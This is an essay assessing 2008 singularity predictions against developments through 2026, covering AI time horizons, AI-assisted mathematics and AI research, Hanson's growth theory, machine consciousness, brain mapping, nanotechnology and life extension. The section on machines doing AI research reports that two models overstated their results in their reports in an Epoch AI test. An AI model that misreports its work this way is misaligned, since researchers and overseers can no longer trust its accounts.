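The research group METR now measures AI progress more directly, using a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that the horizon at 50% success, mainly on software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the horizon would double three more times and reach eight hours by December 2026. By then, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more,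 so progress had at least kept up with the trend.

IEEE Spectrum covered METR's work in July 2025, seventeen years after it printed Nordmann's essay. The magazine reported that, if the exponential trend continued, by 2030 models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person a month.

Nordmann's warning still applies to that forecast, but less strongly. METR's curve tracks the ability in question over several years and many models, whereas the brain-signal forecast was based on two figures. The mistake he described would be to extend the curve to other abilities, such as using a seven-month doubling on software tasks to predict when a robot will tie a shoelace. Vinge had conceded much of this in the same issue, writing that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment. He thought trends could show only that a singularity was possible.

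### Machines that do AI research

An intelligence explosion requires more than rapid progress, because the machines have to make the progress themselves.

Machines can certainly find new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala had used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an advance whose date nobody could predict, and the proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain quantities. This problem in the theory of computation had been open since the late 1970s. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. These results are very hard to reconcile with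 Marcus's guess of 20 to 50 years, at least for reasoning about new situations.

Results in AI research are harder to verify than formal proofs. A computer can check a proof cheaply and with certainty, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Testing a new training method requires training models with it, which takes time and money and often gives an ambiguous result.

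Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

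This is good evidence that AI could not yet run the cycle alone. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up the people who do run it, since the test covered one problem and left out models' help with code, experiments and analysis. AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and at least one measure of progress has accelerated. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) analysed OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text. The error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Nobody has shown how much of the acceleration was due to AI. OpenAI wrote that an avalanche of AI-made advances could conceivably begin in 2027.

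Hawkins's objection has held up so far. He argued that a mind needs training and experience as well as a good design, and that growth consumes matter, energy and time. The resources that experiments need are a limit of this kind. But he concluded that runaway growth would *never* happen, and such a limit could slow the cycle without stopping it.

### Hanson's doubling times

Hanson thought that machines could transform the economy without an intelligence explosion. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for the IEEE Spectrum issue, starts from the history of growth. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, and the farming population about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming population did. Hanson asked what would happen if growth sped up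 once more by a similar factor.

Dividing 15 years by 60 gives a doubling time of three months, which would make an economy sixteen times as large after a year. Dividing by 250 gives about three weeks, which would make it about 100,000 times as large. Hanson's article gives a doubling time of "a week to a month", which is shorter than his figures imply. He suggested the next jump might come by around 2075.

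Two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Nordmann's complaint applies here more than it does to METR. But Hanson also gave a mechanism. He pictured all the tasks in the economy as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on high ground and the tasks machines do best under the sea. As machines improve, the water rises. People usually gain from this, because a machine that does one task well makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But if much of the land is a wide plateau, a small further rise floods most of it at once. Factories could then make machine workers far faster than parents can raise human ones, and the machine workers would get cheaper as computers did. Growth would soar even if machines never became more intelligent than people.

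The economic speedup that Hanson described had not begun by 2026. World output has grown by about 3% a year in the mid-2020s. At that rate it doubles in about 23 years, longer than the 15 that Hanson started from. His theory helps explain why growth hasn't sped up even though machines prove famous theorems. Improving one part of a large system brings diminishing returns, and most jobs combine tasks that AI does well with others that it does badly or can't do at all.

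Hanson was wrong about how advanced machine intelligence would arrive, or at least about the order of events. He thought the best chance of achieving it within a century was to scan a human brain and copy it into a computer, and he told the magazine in 2017 that it would take two to four centuries without such copies. The leading models of 2026 are not copies of anyone's brain. He was also less certain in 2008 than he appeared, because he wrote on his blog that his last draft had said the economy "may" go through such a break, while the printed version said he expected one.

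His theory does offer an early sign of the next transition, which is a clear departure from normal growth. He calculated that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first such departure. A 3% growth rate is not a clear departure, but growth could look ordinary until shortly before the transition began.

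## What became of the doubts about conscious machines, uploading and living forever?

The leading AI models are not copies of brains, so their progress is little evidence about whether anyone can copy a brain or whether the copy would feel anything.

### Horgan's arithmetic

Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, explained the calculation behind the singularitarians' confidence. It assumes that a brain has a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and that each handles about ten signals a second. That makes ten quadrillion operations a second, the figure Kurzweil also used. IBM's Blue Gene/P could in principle reach three quadrillion, and Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass ten quadrillion within a decade. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. In 2024 the American machine El Capitan reached about 170 times Horgan's figure, but nobody had yet uploaded a mind.

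One reason is that the figure may be wrong. It comes from counting each signal as one operation and assuming that nothing else in the brain computes. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that genes and hormones probably process information too, which could make the true total many orders of magnitude larger. Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote about nanotechnology for the issue, goes further on his blog, Soft Machines, where *The slow road to digital matter* appeared. He treats the molecule as the brain's basic unit of computation. A simulation of a chip can ignore its atoms because engineers design transistors to act as clean switches, but evolution had no reason to build brains that way.

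A bigger problem is the missing program, because speed is useless without one. Horgan called this program the neural code, the rules that turn electrical signals into perceptions and memories. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his later update of the article, compares two candidates. Suppose 1 means that a cell fires and 0 means that it doesn't. If only the rate of firing matters, 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing, because each contains three signals. If timing matters, they can mean different things. Six moments allow only seven different totals but 64 different patterns, so the choice of code greatly changes how much a cell can convey. Horgan reported that neuroscientists had several candidates and no idea which was right.

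He overstated what follows from this. An engineer might copy a brain without knowing what its signals mean, just as a monk can copy a book in a language he can't read. But the engineer would still need to know which physical details to copy and how each part responds to the others. Researchers don't know that either, and they have no good way to find out from a living person. Horgan described electrodes that surgeons insert through holes in the skull, at the risk of infection and brain damage. According to *The Singularity*, the abridged text of the issue, even singularitarians conceded that existing interfaces were inadequate and put their hopes in tiny robots.

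### The photodiode, the camera and the robbery

Koch and Tononi asked what a system must have to be conscious. They ruled out many things, including contact with the world, because dreamers have almost none and are still conscious. They also ruled out the ability to form new long-term memories, because a patient known as H.M. lost it after brain surgery but remained conscious. They proposed that a conscious system must have integrated information.

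They imagined a person and a photodiode, a simple light detector, in front of a screen that is either on or off. Both can tell light from dark. The photodiode has only two possible states, so its response carries one bit of information. The person's experience of a dark screen carries far more, because it also rules out a red screen, the Statue of Liberty and countless other sights.

A large number of states isn't enough for consciousness, though. A camera with a million photodiodes can record 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different patterns, and nobody thinks it sees anything. Each photodiode works alone, so cutting the chip in half wouldn't change what either half records, but cutting the connections within a person's cortex would be disastrous. In integrated information theory, the level of consciousness is therefore the information that a whole system generates beyond what its parts generate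 separately, a quantity called Φ (phi). In Tononi's sidebar, Φ is one bit for a single photodiode and zero for the camera.

It follows that a photodiode has a faint trace of experience, which many critics find absurd. Φ is also impractical to calculate, because doing so requires comparing the ways of dividing the system. Even a network of 302 cells has about 4 × 10⁹⁰ possible splits into two parts, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

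For practical use, Koch and Tononi proposed their picture-description test instead. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man* that shows a liquor store robbery. A conscious machine should recognize the robbery and explain that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him. It should not raise the alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol. To be considered as conscious as a person, it would have to describe every scene so well that a judge couldn't tell its descriptions from a person's.

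The leading models of 2026, unlike any program of 2008, can usually describe such a frame correctly, including the toy pistols. It is less clear whether they could match people on *every* picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The models were right only about 17% of the time, mostly because they gave the usual number. Newer models may well do better, but people rarely make this mistake.

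By the 2008 test, machines have come most of the way to consciousness, but the theory's proponents conclude the opposite. Koch wrote in 2008 that ordinary computers could probably reproduce consciousness. But in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Koch, Tononi and colleagues analysed a small network of logic units and a simple computer that simulated it exactly. The two behaved identically, but the analysis divided the computer's hardware into small pieces with little integrated information, whatever program it ran. They concluded that a computer might reproduce everything a person does, perhaps even by simulating each neuron, without having the person's experience.

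If they are right, an uploaded mind on an ordinary computer would talk like the original but feel nothing like what the original felt. Zorpette's premise that consciousness is the processing itself would be false, and uploading would not let a person survive, however good the brain scan.

The theory is far from established. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. The Cogitate Consortium, which brought together supporters of rival theories, tested the theory's predictions on 256 people in a large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony it predicts at the back of the cortex, though the main rival theory also failed some of its tests. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues assumed instead that the right computation is enough for consciousness. They drew a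 checklist of features from several theories and found no strong candidate among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

Whichever side is right, describing pictures was a poor test of consciousness. Mice and infants would fail it, and Koch and Tononi considered both conscious. A language model can pass much of it, whether or not it feels anything, because it has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions. The test also doesn't measure integration, which was supposed to separate the person from the camera.

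Looking inside the machine is more promising. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This links a model's report to something happening inside it, which no picture test can do, but it doesn't show that the model experiences anything.

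### From the worm to the human brain

Koch and Tononi were pessimistic about copying brains because nobody had a working model of how the 302 nerve cells of a one-millimetre roundworm functioned, more than two decades after scientists published the cells' wiring in 1986.

Eighteen years after that, no one has fully simulated the worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about ten separate wiring maps and describes models that crawl in a realistic zigzag. But no one has recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once, and no model reproduces its full behaviour, which includes learning. When experimenters stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, because cells also communicate by releasing chemicals outside the synapses.

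Mapping brains has gone much better than modelling them. For the 2008 issue, Sally Adee visited Janelia Farm, a research campus in Virginia where scientists were starting on the fruit fly. Some of them had high hopes. In passages in Boing Boing's *Reverse engineering the brain, IEEE Spectrum article* (2008), the researcher David Adler imagined a layered map of the human brain, like Google's maps of cities, and saw no reason why engineers couldn't then build a working duplicate in silicon. Janelia's director, Gerry Rubin, was more careful. According to the blog post *The Singularity*, he called the fly brain "a 20-year problem" and thought solving it would bring science one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind.

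Rubin had estimated that tracing the fly's connections by hand would take 250 people two decades, according to Janelia. Automatic tracing software removed most of that work. FlyWire, a project based at Princeton, published the wiring of a female fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Janelia and its partners published the brain and nerve cord of a male, the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The map therefore arrived within Rubin's 20 years, but nobody has yet explained how the fly's brain works.

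| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | State of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in several animals | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Fruit fly | About 167,000 with nerve cord | All | Feeding and grooming circuits, walking |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Simplified tests of computing capacity |

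In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain driving a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. The brain's connections can't change with experience, so it can't form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026), which would be a serious defect in an upload.

Lifelike movement is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a hybrid that he and three colleagues built to show this. They connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained a neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a real fly, but they called it "biologically meaningless" because the trained network had compensated for the wrong brain. Judging a brain model by its behaviour therefore fails for much the same reason as judging consciousness by descriptions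 of pictures.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore separate a simulation, which only has to match what a brain does, from an emulation, which must do so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The person who had hoped to survive would not have survived as a simulation, though a grieving family might not notice the difference for some time.

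Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. The largest human sample mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre, and a whole brain is about 1.4 million times larger. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons. Reconstruction costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

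Processing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern graphics chip is fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain, but that the model needs several times more memory than the chip has. The lack of data is a bigger problem. To map a brain, researchers must cut it into very thin slices after death. The slices show how the cells connect but not how strongly they respond, and nobody can record every cell of a mammal's brain while it is alive. A Stanford group plans to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility and usefulness.

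### Robots in the blood

Kurzweil expected tiny robots to repair the body and scan the brain. Such robots depend on a kind of nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, in which machines with rigid, molecule-sized gears assemble objects atom by atom.

In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones (2008) used a new pancreas to illustrate how long it would take to build an organ atom by atom. A cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells, for a total of about 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. A single tool placing a million atoms a second would need about 250 billion years. Drexler's early solution was an assembler that builds copies of itself. After 60 doublings there would be about 10¹⁸ assemblers, which could finish the pancreas in seconds. The plan therefore depends on making the first assembler work and copy itself reliably.

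Jones objected that ordinary mechanical engineering is a bad guide at that scale. Water molecules constantly jostle anything so small (Brownian motion), so a delicate mechanism shakes and bends. Surfaces stick together strongly, which is bad for gears. Water also behaves like thick syrup, so a swimming bacterium that stops its motor comes to rest within less than the width of an atom. Living cells use these conditions. Their proteins fold themselves into shape, and their molecular motors work by changing shape amid the jostling.

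The magazine's contents page claimed that such robots "violate the laws of physics", as Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out, but Jones's article did not. He accepted that cells prove complex molecular machinery is possible, and expected useful medical devices to resemble biology much more than clockwork. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech* notes that microscopes have positioned single atoms at room temperature for decades despite the jostling. This is good evidence that atomic precision is possible, but the microscope's tip is attached to a large, steady instrument, while a robot adrift in the blood has nothing to hold it still.

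Jones has been right so far. He expected no nanotechnological rapture within a century, while Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. Soft Machines describes that technology as still largely unrealized. The closest thing to a medical nanobot in wide use is the fatty particle that carried the genetic material in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines. The particle assembles itself, as Jones had recommended, but does not repair anything. Powerful AI might speed up the search for better designs, but Jones doubts that it would make a design based on the wrong physics work.

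### Escape velocity

Kurzweil has postponed his promise of long life. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected the most diligent and well-informed people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, meaning that medicine would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He now expects medical nanorobots in the 2030s.

Death rates show no sign of this yet. For people to reach escape velocity at 65, the remaining life expectancy of 65-year-olds would have to rise by most of a year every year. In the United States it rose by about one year between 2008 and 2024, from just under 19 years to just under 20, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. Covid explains some of the slowness, but the slowdown began before it. Olshansky and colleagues, in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024),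 studied ten long-lived or wealthy populations from 1990 to 2019 and found that gains in life expectancy had mostly slowed. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself.

Kurzweil is betting on that "unless". Trials can test it in a way that past death rates can't, but their results have been modest. Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, reliably lengthens the lives of mice. In the PEARL trial, which Moel and colleagues reported in 2025, volunteers took one of two low weekly doses or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug made no significant difference to abdominal fat, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. The trial was too small and short to measure any effect on lifespan.

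A more radical approach is to switch on genes that return old cells to a younger state. In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, which mainly tests safety, in people with damaged optic nerves. Even if the treatment restored some sight, researchers would have to show that it was safe in the rest of the body and that it delayed death, and they are very unlikely to do both by 2030.
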